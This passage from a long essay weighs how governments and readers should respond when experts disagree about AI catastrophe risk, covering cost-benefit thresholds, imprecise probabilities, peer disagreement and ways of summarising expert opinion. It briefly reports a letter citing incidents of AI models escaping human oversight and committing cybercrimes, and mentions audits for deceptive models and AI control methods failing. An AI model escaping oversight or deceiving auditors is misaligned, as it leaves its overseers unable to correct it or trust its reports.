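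More information can bring agreement about a policy without bringing agreement about the risk. An alarm would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 5.7% and the concerned experts' from 20% to 92.6%. The range would be much wider, but all of it would be above 4%, where the safeguard becomes better than proceeding. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund evaluations of AI systems, because the adversarial collaboration found few questions whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. An evaluation can be worth its cost if some possible result would change what the sceptics want to do.

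### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the estimates

Some people think governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none works here. The first is to use past frequencies, but nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened. The second is to use a theory, as forecasters do when they calculate the risk of asteroid impacts from physical laws, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third is subjective judgement, which they describe as guesswork.

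Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a good track record shows whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. The number is large because the two forecast different events, most of which are not rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough. Overestimates of rare events are easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, though a forecaster who does well on a thousand other rare events could still be wrong about AI.

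Their political argument doesn't depend on these calculations. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes an explanation to the people its policies burden. They also distrust cost-benefit analysis when the stakes are this high. Counting everyone who might ever live can make extinction so bad that a tiny probability of it justifies almost anything. The calculation with American lives has the same weakness, because counting the whole world's population would multiply every budget by about 24, and counting future generations would multiply it by far more.

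Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, but through policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. In the formula, *b* must exceed *k*. This test is stricter than beating inaction at 0.12%, because it rules out any precaution whose only benefit is to prevent catastrophe, however small its drawbacks. Few people hold fire insurance to this standard, though hardly anyone disputes the risk of fire.

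A reader commenting on the essay asks whether policies should also have to be helpful if the risk is high. This extra condition changes nothing for policies that reduce the risk, because their benefits grow as *p* rises. It matters for policies that might increase the risk, such as subsidies for the rapid spread of powerful models, which could be excellent if the risk is negligible but terrible if it is 20%.

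The same reader points out that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk", which is a confident judgement about a risk they think nobody can estimate. We can know whether something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as we know that wearing a seat belt makes us safer without knowing how likely a crash is. But whether restrictions raise or lower x-risk is also disputed, so their claim needs as much support as the estimates they reject.

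### Common ground between two opposed forecasts

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who take a much more alarming view. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had written a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the statement's first draft.

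All of them think that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during and after training. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for independent safety researchers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow the industry. They also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that a rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

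The statement is good evidence that some measures appeal to people with very different expectations, though licensing and pauses are not on the agreed list. It is weaker evidence that those measures pass the all-members test, because the signatories give no costs and don't say how much risk each measure would remove. They may also disagree about how much to spend. The AI 2027 team expects methods of controlling AI without aligning it to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect such methods to help. In a separate reply, AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team also rejects the idea that some risks can be set apart as "speculative" and given low priority.

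*AI preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, looks for robust policies without asking experts for probabilities. It selects twenty policy options that perform well in all five of its scenarios for the future of AI, which include an arms race between the US and China and a period of international cooperation. If a policy beats inaction in every scenario, it does so whatever probabilities experts give the scenarios. But this strict standard excludes insurance, which loses money in any scenario where nothing goes wrong. *AI preparedness* uses a looser standard, "performs well", which depends more on the judgement of whoever scores the policies.

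### Applying the test to American policy

By December 2026, the United States had a mix of state laws, voluntary commitments and federal bills. California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

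Three bills before Congress go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

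The table gives an invented cost through 2100 for each of six kinds of measure, and the share of the catastrophe risk that each would have to remove to be worth that cost. It uses the same $3,400 trillion loss as before, applies no discounting and leaves out all other benefits.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Share to remove at 0.12% | Share to remove at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $100 million a year | 0.18% | 0.001% |
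| Government evaluations | $500 million a year | 0.9% | 0.005% |
| Outside audits | $1 billion a year | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| Stronger security | $5 billion a year | 9% | 0.05% |
| Licensing | $20 billion a year | 36% | 0.2% |
| One-year pause | $1 trillion once | 25% | 0.15% |

Incident reporting and security have the strongest case for passing even if the risk of catastrophe is ignored. Companies and governments already have reason to prevent the theft of models and to learn from failures. In September, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, joined many other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders that cited incidents over the summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. Someone who assigns zero probability to human extinction can still want fewer such incidents. However, the threshold of $5 billion a year is a guess, and so is whether the benefits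 exceed it.

The case for audits and evaluations at every probability in the range depends on assumed costs. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and accepts the figures in the table would have to believe that audits remove about 1/55 of the risk, or prevent enough ordinary harm to make up the difference, to consider them worthwhile. That seems plausible if auditors can inspect whatever they need and someone acts on what they find. It is less plausible for voluntary audits, which cover only what the companies allow, a limit criticised in the ARI letter.

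Licensing is harder to justify at the bottom of the range, because few sceptics will believe that a licence removes a third of the risk. But its cost may be lower than assumed in the table. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If companies already wait for approval, the bill adds only the difference in cost between an informal licence and a legal one.

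Pauses hold up worst across the range of probabilities. A sceptic who doesn't expect AI to displace humans until around 2450 would expect a one-year pause now to remove hardly any of the risk by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting development would make things worse, and if so, a pause would fail even if it cost nothing. The power to pause is easier to defend than a pause because it costs little until someone uses it. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait given the pace of AI. In the monitoring example, this delay would mean having the safeguard ready without the alarm.

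### Taking every expert into account

Under the precautionary principle, as usually stated, governments should guard against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued that it fails as a rule for choosing actions but works as a rule for forming beliefs. Peterson's version includes the ecumenical principle, which requires a decision-maker to consider the views of all the experts, not just the most prominent. Under this principle, a decision-maker must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some of them believe, and must not believe what none of them believes.

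Peterson wanted to avoid probabilities because an average of the experts' numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows. Elkin agrees about averages but replies that a set of probabilities avoids the problem. Elkin also finds an inconsistency in Peterson's version of the principle. If a minister may believe whatever some experts believe, the minister may side with the most influential ones and ignore the rest, which the principle was supposed to prevent. In the two-group example, the minister could adopt the sceptics' view. Elkin would have the minister keep both 0.12% and 20% in the set.

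A government can consider every expert's view without giving each expert a veto. Elkin suggests two decision rules for use with the set, maximality and a rule that compares options by their worst cases, and either could count as precautionary. In the three-policy example, a government using the worst-case rule halts because of the highest estimate. A government that refuses to act until a measure passes the all-members test proceeds because of the lowest estimate. Both have considered every expert's view, so the ecumenical principle doesn't determine how cautious to be.

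### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

A policy that everyone supports can still be a bad one. In an example from the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, two men agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Suppose each gives himself a 90% chance, and values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so both prefer to fight. But each wants the duel only if he believes his chance of winning is above five in six, and both beliefs can't be true.

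Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another if all its members do. Mongin (2015) objects in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the principle treats people who agree for conflicting reasons the same as people who agree for the same reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two countries that both choose war because each expects to win it. Jasper and Kamal, who each expected a different kind of film, are a lower-stakes example.

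AI policy could easily produce spurious unanimity. For example, safety campaigners might support a licensing law because they are 90% sure that the regulator will be strict, while companies support it because they are 90% sure that the regulator will be lenient. Both would prefer no licensing to the kind the other side expects, the campaigners because lenient licensing would falsely reassure people. Each side would therefore withdraw its support if it came to share the other's expectation.

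In 2014, Gilboa and Schmeidler, with Larry Samuelson, proposed a test for such cases. A policy passes if there is a single set of beliefs under which everyone affected would still favour it. The duel fails this test, and so does the licensing law if each side needs more than an even chance of getting the regulator it wants.

People can support the same policy for different but compatible reasons. The organisations behind the ARI letter range from the Institute for Family Studies to the Future of Life Institute, and some probably care more about children's use of chatbots than about extinction. Mandatory audits could help with both, so an organisation can support them for one reason without rejecting the other. The letter also gives a shared reason, that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Likewise, AI researchers who favour slowing frontier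 development can be in real agreement about that policy even if they disagree about the size of the risk.

People who share the same values can still reach a fragile agreement. Suppose one expert gives audits a 90% chance of catching deceptive models and a 10% chance of catching security flaws, while another gives the reverse. Each success is worth 2 units and the audits cost 1. Both experts expect a benefit of 2 units, and every weighted average of their probabilities gives the same result, so the policy passes across the whole convex hull. But somebody who accepts both experts' doubts gives each success a 10% chance and expects a benefit of only 0.4 units, which is less than the audits cost. A panel should therefore ask not only whether its members support a measure but why.

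### Does unanimity protect the status quo?

In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) work out what a government can infer from unanimous support when people differ in both their values and their sets of probabilities. They say that a person *unambiguously* prefers one policy to another if it has a higher expected value under every probability function in that person's set. They prove that if a government must follow every unambiguous preference that everybody shares, it may use only probability functions considered plausible by everyone to whom it gives any weight. If France puts the chance of severe warming at 10–50% and Britain puts it at 40–60%, a European government that gives weight to both may use only probabilities in the range 40–50%.

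When the ranges don't overlap, as in the two-group example, the government can meet this condition only by giving some people no weight. If everyone has a single probability and no two are the same, one person becomes a dictator. Spurious unanimity causes the problem, because the condition forces the government to approve of a duel that both people agree to only because each expects to win.

Danan and colleagues therefore restrict the condition to choices where everyone values the outcomes the same way. The government may then use any probability function in the convex hull of everyone's opinions, which for France and Britain means 10–60%. The three-policy example qualifies, since both groups agree about the costs and the loss. The restricted condition is a further argument for staying within the hull, but not for using all of it, because a government that relies on the linear pool alone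 also satisfies it.

Comparing policies at every probability in the experts' range applies the "belief-neutral" criterion, which Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed in 2014 for planners who suspect that some people's beliefs are distorted but don't know whose. According to *Robust Social Planning* (2025), this criterion can't rank every pair of policies, because it ranks one above another only if it is better under all plausible beliefs.

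This incompleteness is behind the charge that unanimity favours the status quo. Danan and colleagues require a government to act if everyone agrees, but they don't forbid it to act otherwise. Forbidding that would turn the all-members test into a veto for the most sceptical expert. For a policy that halves the risk, inaction passes the same test only if the policy costs more than 10 units. Between 0.06 and 10 units, neither option is better under every member, so a government that rejects the policy is favouring inaction for some other reason.

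The result also depends on what counts as inaction. Suppose a law that halves the risk and costs 2 units is already in force. Repealing it would be worse at 20%, so a government that changes the law only when the change is better at every probability in the range must keep it. The same government could not pass the law if it didn't already exist. Similarly, someone who took a halt as the default could demand that AI companies show that proceeding is better at every probability, and at 20% it isn't.

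Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof should fall on those who propose restrictions, because restrictions limit people's freedom. This is a serious reason, but it doesn't apply to measures that restrict nobody, such as hiring government experts. The concerned experts can answer that a company which exposes everyone to a 20% risk of catastrophe also owes them a justification. Neither argument comes from the set of probabilities. A government can use the all-members test to find measures it should adopt at once, but for anything between 0.06 and 10 units it has to say how much caution it wants and who should bear the burden of proof.

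## Should learning of the disagreement turn your own credence into a range?

Suppose a reader puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, then learns that one group of informed people says 0.12% and another says 20%. The reader could adopt the whole range as their credence, work out a new single number, or stay at 5%. Philosophers have defended all three responses, mostly for disputes between equally well-informed people.

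### Two principles for peers

In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler defend adopting a range when epistemic peers disagree, meaning people with the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. One of their two starting principles, the Reasonable Range Principle, requires that a peer's new opinion stay within the range of views in the dispute. If one forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and another gives it 90%, neither should move to 50% because they disagree, since both think rain is much more likely than that. Likewise, a reader who responds to the dispute about AI with "fifty-fifty, nobody knows" has left the range, since 50% is more than twice the concerned experts' figure.

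This principle conflicts with the usual verdict on the two doctors, which is that a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage should become more confident after learning that a colleague is 96% sure. Elkin and Wheeler call that response unreasonable between peers, because the colleague thinks a mistake slightly more likely than the first doctor does, so the colleague's opinion can't be a reason to think it less likely. That is right if the two doctors would make the same errors. But if each worked out the dose separately, even from the same chart, their agreement makes an arithmetic slip less likely, and both can reasonably become more confident.

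The second principle is Preservation of Irrelevant Evidence. If all the peers think that one event has no bearing on another, and still think so after learning of the dispute, the resolution should keep that judgement. In Elkin and Wheeler's example, two meteorologists disagree about tomorrow's rain and about a biased coin, but agree that the rain and the coin are unrelated.

| | First meteorologist | Second meteorologist | Average |
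|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Heads | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Rain and heads | 8% | 33% | 20.5% |
| Rain, after heads | 40% | 55% | 51.25% |
| Rain, after tails | 40% | 55% | 45% |

Someone who adopts the average will raise their probability of rain on learning that the coin landed heads. As with the two safeguards, averaging has created a connection that neither person believes in. Elkin and Wheeler argue that the averager must either keep treating the coin as irrelevant, which leads to bets with an expected loss, or accept the connection and be willing to pay for the result of a coin toss to forecast the weather. The set containing only the two meteorologists' probability functions avoids both problems, though its convex hull again includes averages that connect the two events.

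Paying for the coin toss makes sense if a person who is right about coins is more likely to be right about rain. The second meteorologist gave heads three times the probability that the first did, so heads shifts the averager's weights from 50–50 to 75–25 in the second one's favour, and the forecast of rain moves with them. Elkin and Wheeler describe a case of this kind, in which two people know that two urns have the same contents. One thinks each urn holds 99 red balls and one white, and the other thinks the reverse. Before they discover their disagreement, each thinks a draw from one urn is irrelevant to the other. Once they discover it, someone who gives both views equal weight should respond to a red ball from the first urn by raising their probability of red from the second from 50% to 98%.

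Forecasts about AI are closer to the weather case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters predicted the cost of green hydrogen more accurately than the domain experts did, and they also gave lower estimates of extinction risk from AI. A reader who averages the two groups' whole outlooks would therefore treat expensive hydrogen as evidence that AI is safer. The institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views about long-run risk, so there is little reason to update this way. This is a good argument against averaging whole outlooks, but the problem doesn't arise for a reader who wants only one number for one event.

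Elkin and Wheeler also use prices to explain why a peer should move to the range. At 5%, the reader would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the catastrophe happens. The sceptics wouldn't pay more than 0.12 cents, which is a sign that 5 cents may be too much, so the reader should lower their buying price to 0.12 cents. The concerned experts wouldn't sell for less than 20 cents, so the reader should raise their selling price to 20 cents. But this reasoning applies each group's opinion to only one of the two prices. The concerned experts would also pay 20 cents, which is equally a sign that 5 cents may be too little, yet this doesn't affect the reader's buying price. A reader who counted both groups' opinions for each price might have no reason to change either.

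### Does unspecific evidence call for an unspecific credence?

James Joyce's argument for ranges doesn't depend on disagreement. Suppose all you know about a coin is that its chance of heads is somewhere between 5% and 95%. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reports Joyce's view that a credence of exactly 50% would treat the other possible chances as if you had some reason to exclude them. Joyce concludes that your opinion should include every number from 5% to 95%.

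Joyce also points out how much a single credence can commit you to. If you spread your credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1, then all 101 possible numbers of heads in 100 tosses are equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, slightly more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that someone who knows nothing about the coin has grounds to prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one.

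Evidence about AI risk seems to be the right kind for this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evidence that is balanced because there is too little of it from evidence that is balanced because parts of it conflict, and AI risk has some of both. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) notes that some defenders of ranges think a range is called for when experts who share the same evidence have an entrenched disagreement.

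However, the argument doesn't produce the range from 0.12% to 20%. In the coin example, we know that the chance of heads is between 5% and 95%. Nobody knows that the objective chance of AI catastrophe is between 0.12% and 20%, because those figures are only two groups' median opinions. As Carr points out, if only knowledge of objective chances could narrow a range, nearly every uncertain opinion would have to run from 0 to 1.

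Clifton gives a more everyday version of the argument in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagining a friend who states probabilities to eight digits and suggesting that anything finer than about one in a thousand is arbitrary. Most people would agree, but this supports replacing 5% with something like 4–6%, and gives no reason to extend the range down to 0.12% or up to 20%.

### Treating the experts as evidence

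Stewart and Ojea Quintana advised anyone who wants to learn from experts to treat the experts' opinions as data. Statisticians call this the supra-Bayesian approach, and it gives the reader a single new credence.

The reader's 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the reader thinks the concerned experts would be three times as likely to say 20% if a catastrophe were coming as if one were not, and the sceptics a third as likely to say 0.12%. The two reports then cancel out, and the reader stays at 5%. If the reader thinks the sceptics would have said 0.12% in either case, only the concerned experts' report counts, and the odds rise to 3 to 19, or 13.6%. If the reader instead thinks the concerned experts would have said 20% in either case, only the sceptics' report counts, and the odds fall to 1 to 57, or 1.7%.

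The reader must also judge how much the experts' opinions overlap. Suppose only the concerned experts' reports count, and each of the 11 alone would justify a factor of three. In a common model, the experts' errors follow bell curves on the log-odds scale, with the same correlation *r* between any two. Then *n* experts who give the same answer count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

| Correlation between experts' errors | Equivalent number of independent experts | Reader's new probability |
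|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 28.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 13.6% |

People who work in the same field, read the same papers and know each other probably belong near the bottom of the table. Even there, the answer differs by a factor of two depending on whether you choose 0.5 or 0.9.

The institute recruited these two groups because they disagreed. It could probably have found 11 people near 0.12% and 11 near 20% whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so the existence of the two groups should hardly change the reader's credence. Weeks of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, which is more informative, although that too could happen in either case.

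Defenders of ranges can reply that the reader gets a single number only by supplying exact figures for the experts' reliability and overlap, which the evidence doesn't settle. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that even a good forecasting record on other questions wouldn't show whom to trust on AI existential risk. The Bayesian can assign probabilities to the possible levels of reliability and average again, but those probabilities need support too.

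I think this reply succeeds in showing that the reader's number is partly a guess.

It doesn't show that the reader should adopt the experts' range. Someone who can't choose between the three views of the experts' reliability ends up with a range of 1.7–13.6%. That range comes from doubts about the experts, and it would be different for a reader who had started with a credence of 1% or 30%.

### Uncertainty about which credence is right

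Carr accepts that evidence can be imprecise but denies that credences should be. Carr borrows an example from Elga in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Defenders of ranges say that any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste would be arbitrary. Carr replies that a range of 20–80% is just as arbitrary, since nothing in the evidence favours it over 20–80.001%.

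One could avoid the sharp cut-off by giving the probabilities in the set different weights, with less weight towards the edges. Carr thinks these weights would just be the person's credences about which probability the evidence supports. On this view, someone with imprecise evidence should have an ordinary credence and be uncertain whether it is the rational one. The reader could say "5%, but I'm not sure that's the figure the evidence supports". Carr adds that someone who is 50% confident that the unknown coin will land heads isn't claiming that its chance of heads is 50%, and can say so.

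A related view is that a distribution over probabilities already contains everything a range is supposed to express. Suppose the reader gives a 30% chance that the evidence supports a credence of 0.12%, a 50% chance that it supports 5%, and a 20% chance that it supports 20%. Under a principle that Carr mentions but does not rely on, the reader's own credence would be the weighted average, 6.5%. The distribution also shows that most of the 6.5% comes from the possibility that the concerned experts are right, which neither the average nor the range shows.

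The objection about arbitrary endpoints is weaker for a panel, because the experts themselves supplied 0.12% and 20%. But it still applies to the choice of these 22 people over others. Carr's alternative is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which number the reader should hold. Carr thinks it shouldn't, because a theory on which we should suspend judgement about which credence is rational would contradict itself by specifying one. Still, a reader who follows Carr avoids dilation and the problem with Elga's two bets, and can be just as frank about how little the evidence settles.

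Castro and Hart (2019), in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, criticise a different defence of ranges. Some philosophers say that when several attitudes to a question all seem reasonable, the only permitted attitude is the broad one that includes them all. Under Elkin and Wheeler's proposal, all parties to a dispute would likewise adopt the same set. But if people can reasonably disagree on the same evidence, the reader can respect both groups without adopting a range, by regarding 0.12%, 5% and 20% as three permissible opinions.

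### Staying at 5%

The steadfast view is that disagreement alone need not change your mind. The philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that when only two people disagree, they may not have enough evidence about who is more reliable to justify a change. Elkin and Wheeler reply that lacking evidence about reliability doesn't mean having no evidence at all. If you ignore a peer's opinion, you treat it as irrelevant, and you need a reason for that.

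People often have a reason to give one group's estimate less weight. They may know that the group misunderstood the question, overlooked an important result or has a financial interest in the answer. But the reason has to be independent of the dispute. If readers could conclude that a group is unreliable just because its estimate is 20%, they could dismiss anyone who disagreed with them.

The participants in the adversarial collaboration mostly stood firm, since eight weeks of discussion hardly brought the two groups closer. Perhaps they were stubborn, or perhaps each side concluded from the discussions that the other was weighing the arguments badly. In the second case, they no longer regarded each other as peers, and Elkin and Wheeler's argument doesn't apply to them.

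You can also be justified in keeping your credence when most of your peers share it. Elkin and Wheeler allow that if nine peers agree and a tenth doesn't, the tenth may have made a mistake and should join the others. A reader at 5% is at the median of the 1,321 researchers in the AI Impacts survey. This is some reassurance, but those researchers agree far less than the nine peers do, since 47% of them said 10% or more.

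### Can a range be more accurate than a number?

Some philosophers think that the only purpose of a credence is to be accurate, so a good argument for ranges would have to show that they improve accuracy. Forecasters measure accuracy with scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to what happens. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, is *strictly proper*, meaning that anyone with a single credence expects the smallest penalty only by reporting that credence. For example, someone with a credence of 5% expects a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting 5% and 0.05 for reporting 10%.

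Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no numerical score does the same for imprecise probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this theorem to argue that Joyce must give up one of two claims he holds: that credences are rational because of their accuracy, and that they should often be imprecise.

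One simple way to score a range is to average the Brier penalties for its two ends. The range from 0.12% to 20% then gets a penalty of 0.819 if the catastrophe happens and 0.020 if it doesn't. A single credence of 10% gets lower penalties in both cases, 0.81 and 0.01, so anyone who thinks that evidence can require the range should reject this score.

Schoenfield proves that, on a yes-or-no question, scores without this defect still give no reason to prefer a range. Suppose accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a range scores *s* if the event happens. As a single credence rises from 0 to 1, its score if the event happens rises continuously from 0 to 1, so some credence also scores *s*. That credence and the range must also be equally accurate if the event doesn't happen. Otherwise, one would never do worse than the other and would sometimes do better, which is the defect the score was supposed to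 avoid. So for every range, some single credence is exactly as accurate in both cases.

One might object that an imprecise opinion should have an imprecise score. Schoenfield has a second proof that allows any kind of score, but it covers only ranges centred on 50%, such as the one for the unknown coin, so it doesn't apply to 0.12–20%.

A tie in accuracy doesn't count against the range either, so the reader could still adopt it for other reasons. Schoenfield argues that such ties are a problem for someone who cares only about accuracy. If a range centred on 50% is always as accurate as 50%, accuracy can't explain why a person who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of exactly 50% in heads. Those who think that rationality also requires matching one's opinion to the evidence can explain this, but they have to give up the idea that accuracy explains every requirement of rationality.

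Other replies question what the scores measure. *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* argues that the accuracy arguments fail if an imprecise credence is an indeterminate one. It adds, following William James, that there are many ways to value truth, which can leave even someone who cares only about truth in an indeterminate state. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that some measures of accuracy favor imprecise credences, but only when combined with certain decision rules. Anyone who wants to settle the question by accuracy therefore has to choose a measure and a decision rule first.

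### Getting people to report a range honestly

Even if the theorems leave open whether anyone should have a range, people running a survey might want to find out who has one. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary score such as Brier's can reveal a person's set of probabilities if they are asked which forecasts they would find acceptable. What their answers reveal depends on their decision rule.

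- Under E-admissibility, only 0.12% and 20% are acceptable, so the answers reproduce the set exactly.
- Under maximality, every forecast from 0.12% to 20% is acceptable, so the answers give the convex hull.
- Under gamma-maximin, only 20% is acceptable.

With the Brier score, gamma-maximin always selects the number in the range closest to 50%. A forecast of 20% has a worst-case expected penalty of 0.16, compared with about 0.18 for a forecast of 5%. In a survey about AI, a cautious person who is torn between the two groups could therefore write down 20% and look just like a convinced member of the concerned group.

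*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers how a decision-maker can get forecasters to report their ranges truthfully. Forecasters with a range can't always tell which report would earn them the better score, because different probabilities in the range favour different reports. The paper proposes that the decision-maker say in advance how they will turn a range into a decision. One fixed rule isn't enough. If the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, a forecaster whose range is 0.12–20% does equally well by reporting 10.06%. But if the decision-maker will toss a coin to choose between the lower and upper ends, and the forecaster judges each case by the same end of their own range, the forecaster does best by reporting the true range of 0.12–20%.

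This helps an organiser who wants honest ranges from forecasters, but it doesn't settle whether the reader should have a range. It also works only for questions that resolve while someone is still there to award the scores.

### Who counts as a peer

The case for adopting the range is strongest when the people who disagree are peers, share their evidence and have no independent way to tell who is mistaken. The sceptics and the concerned experts only partly meet these conditions. They exchanged arguments for weeks, but most of the sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned experts were specialists in AI risk, so their training may lead them to different errors. If the groups know different things, it is better to treat their opinions as evidence, and the right answer could even be outside their range.

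The reader is probably not a peer of either group. Members of both groups typically spent dozens of hours on the project, so someone who arrived at 5% after an evening's reading has little reason to count that figure as a third expert opinion. Elkin and Wheeler's argument doesn't settle what such a person should do, because it concerns how peers should respond to disagreement with each other.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers described being in roughly this position in October 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had always worried more about climate change, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI.

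Gowers read the arguments instead of averaging anyone's estimates or adopting their range. He pictures the arguments in layers: the objections that occur to everyone, the standard answers to them, the answers to those answers, and so on. He concluded that his own reasons for not worrying had come almost entirely from the first layer. In a three-hour conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, Gowers's main argument had been that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

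For an outsider like this, the disagreement mostly shows how much they have left to read. Adopting the range from 0.12% to 20% would describe the experts accurately, but it would not supply the arguments the outsider is missing. Someone who can follow those arguments can keep 5% for now and expect it to change, without knowing in which direction. Someone without time to read them needs another way to judge the experts, and if there is none, the range is at least no more arbitrary than 5%.

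## Does a range report the disagreement more faithfully than an average?

Most people learn about experts' disagreement over AI from news stories, where someone else has already chosen how to summarise it. Whether a range is more faithful than an average depends on what readers need to know, such as what the experts think or how firmly they think it. At the least, the summary shouldn't mislead readers, and it should help with any decision they have to make.

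### Five ways to publish the same answers

Suppose 99 experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and one puts it at 90%. The mean is 1.9%, the median is 1% and the range is 1–90%. Now suppose 50 experts say 1% and 50 say 90%. The mean and the median both rise to 45.5%, but the range is still 1–90%. Readers who see only the range can't tell a lone dissenter from an even split.

For the evenly split panel, though, the averages are worse, because 45.5% matches nobody's view and hides the dispute. A reporter can also get a different figure from the same estimates by choosing another kind of average. The linear and geometric pools of the two-group example differ about sixfold, and few readers would think to ask which was used.

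A histogram, which shows how many experts gave each answer, avoids both problems. The most complete format is a list of each expert's estimate and reasons.

| Format | What readers learn | False conclusion it invites | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The balance point of the answers | The experts roughly agree | A planner who needs one number to calculate expected losses |
| Median | The middle answer | Very high and low answers are rare | A reader curious about the typical expert |
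| Range | The lowest and highest answers | The experts are evenly split, or all unsure | A government looking for policies that hold up at every estimate |
| Histogram | Every answer and how many people gave it | The most popular answer has the best support | An analyst who wants to choose a pooling rule |
| Estimates with reasons | Every answer and the thinking behind it | The best-written argument is the soundest | Someone with time to weigh the arguments |

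The first four formats don't show how firmly anyone holds an opinion. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), gives the example of two people who both put an event at 30%, though one knows the science well and the other barely knows it. The draft generally advises against asking people how uncertain they are about their own probabilities, but makes an exception for this case. Asking each person how much new information might change their 30% would show the difference between them.

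Publishing experts' reasons also has drawbacks. Hardly anyone will read a hundred explanations. Reasons can also reveal who gave an answer, because experts may refer to their own research. According to CCSP, organisers typically publish the experts' names but don't link them to particular answers, so that nobody gives a safe answer out of fear of their peers.

### What readers see in a range

A range doesn't show how the estimates are distributed between its ends, so readers make their own assumptions. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes experiments in which Dieckmann and colleagues gave people a range and asked which values in it were most likely. About as many people thought all the values were equally likely as thought the middle ones were most likely. Only a few chose the extremes, which is the right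 answer for the two-group example, and even fewer did so when the range came with a best estimate.

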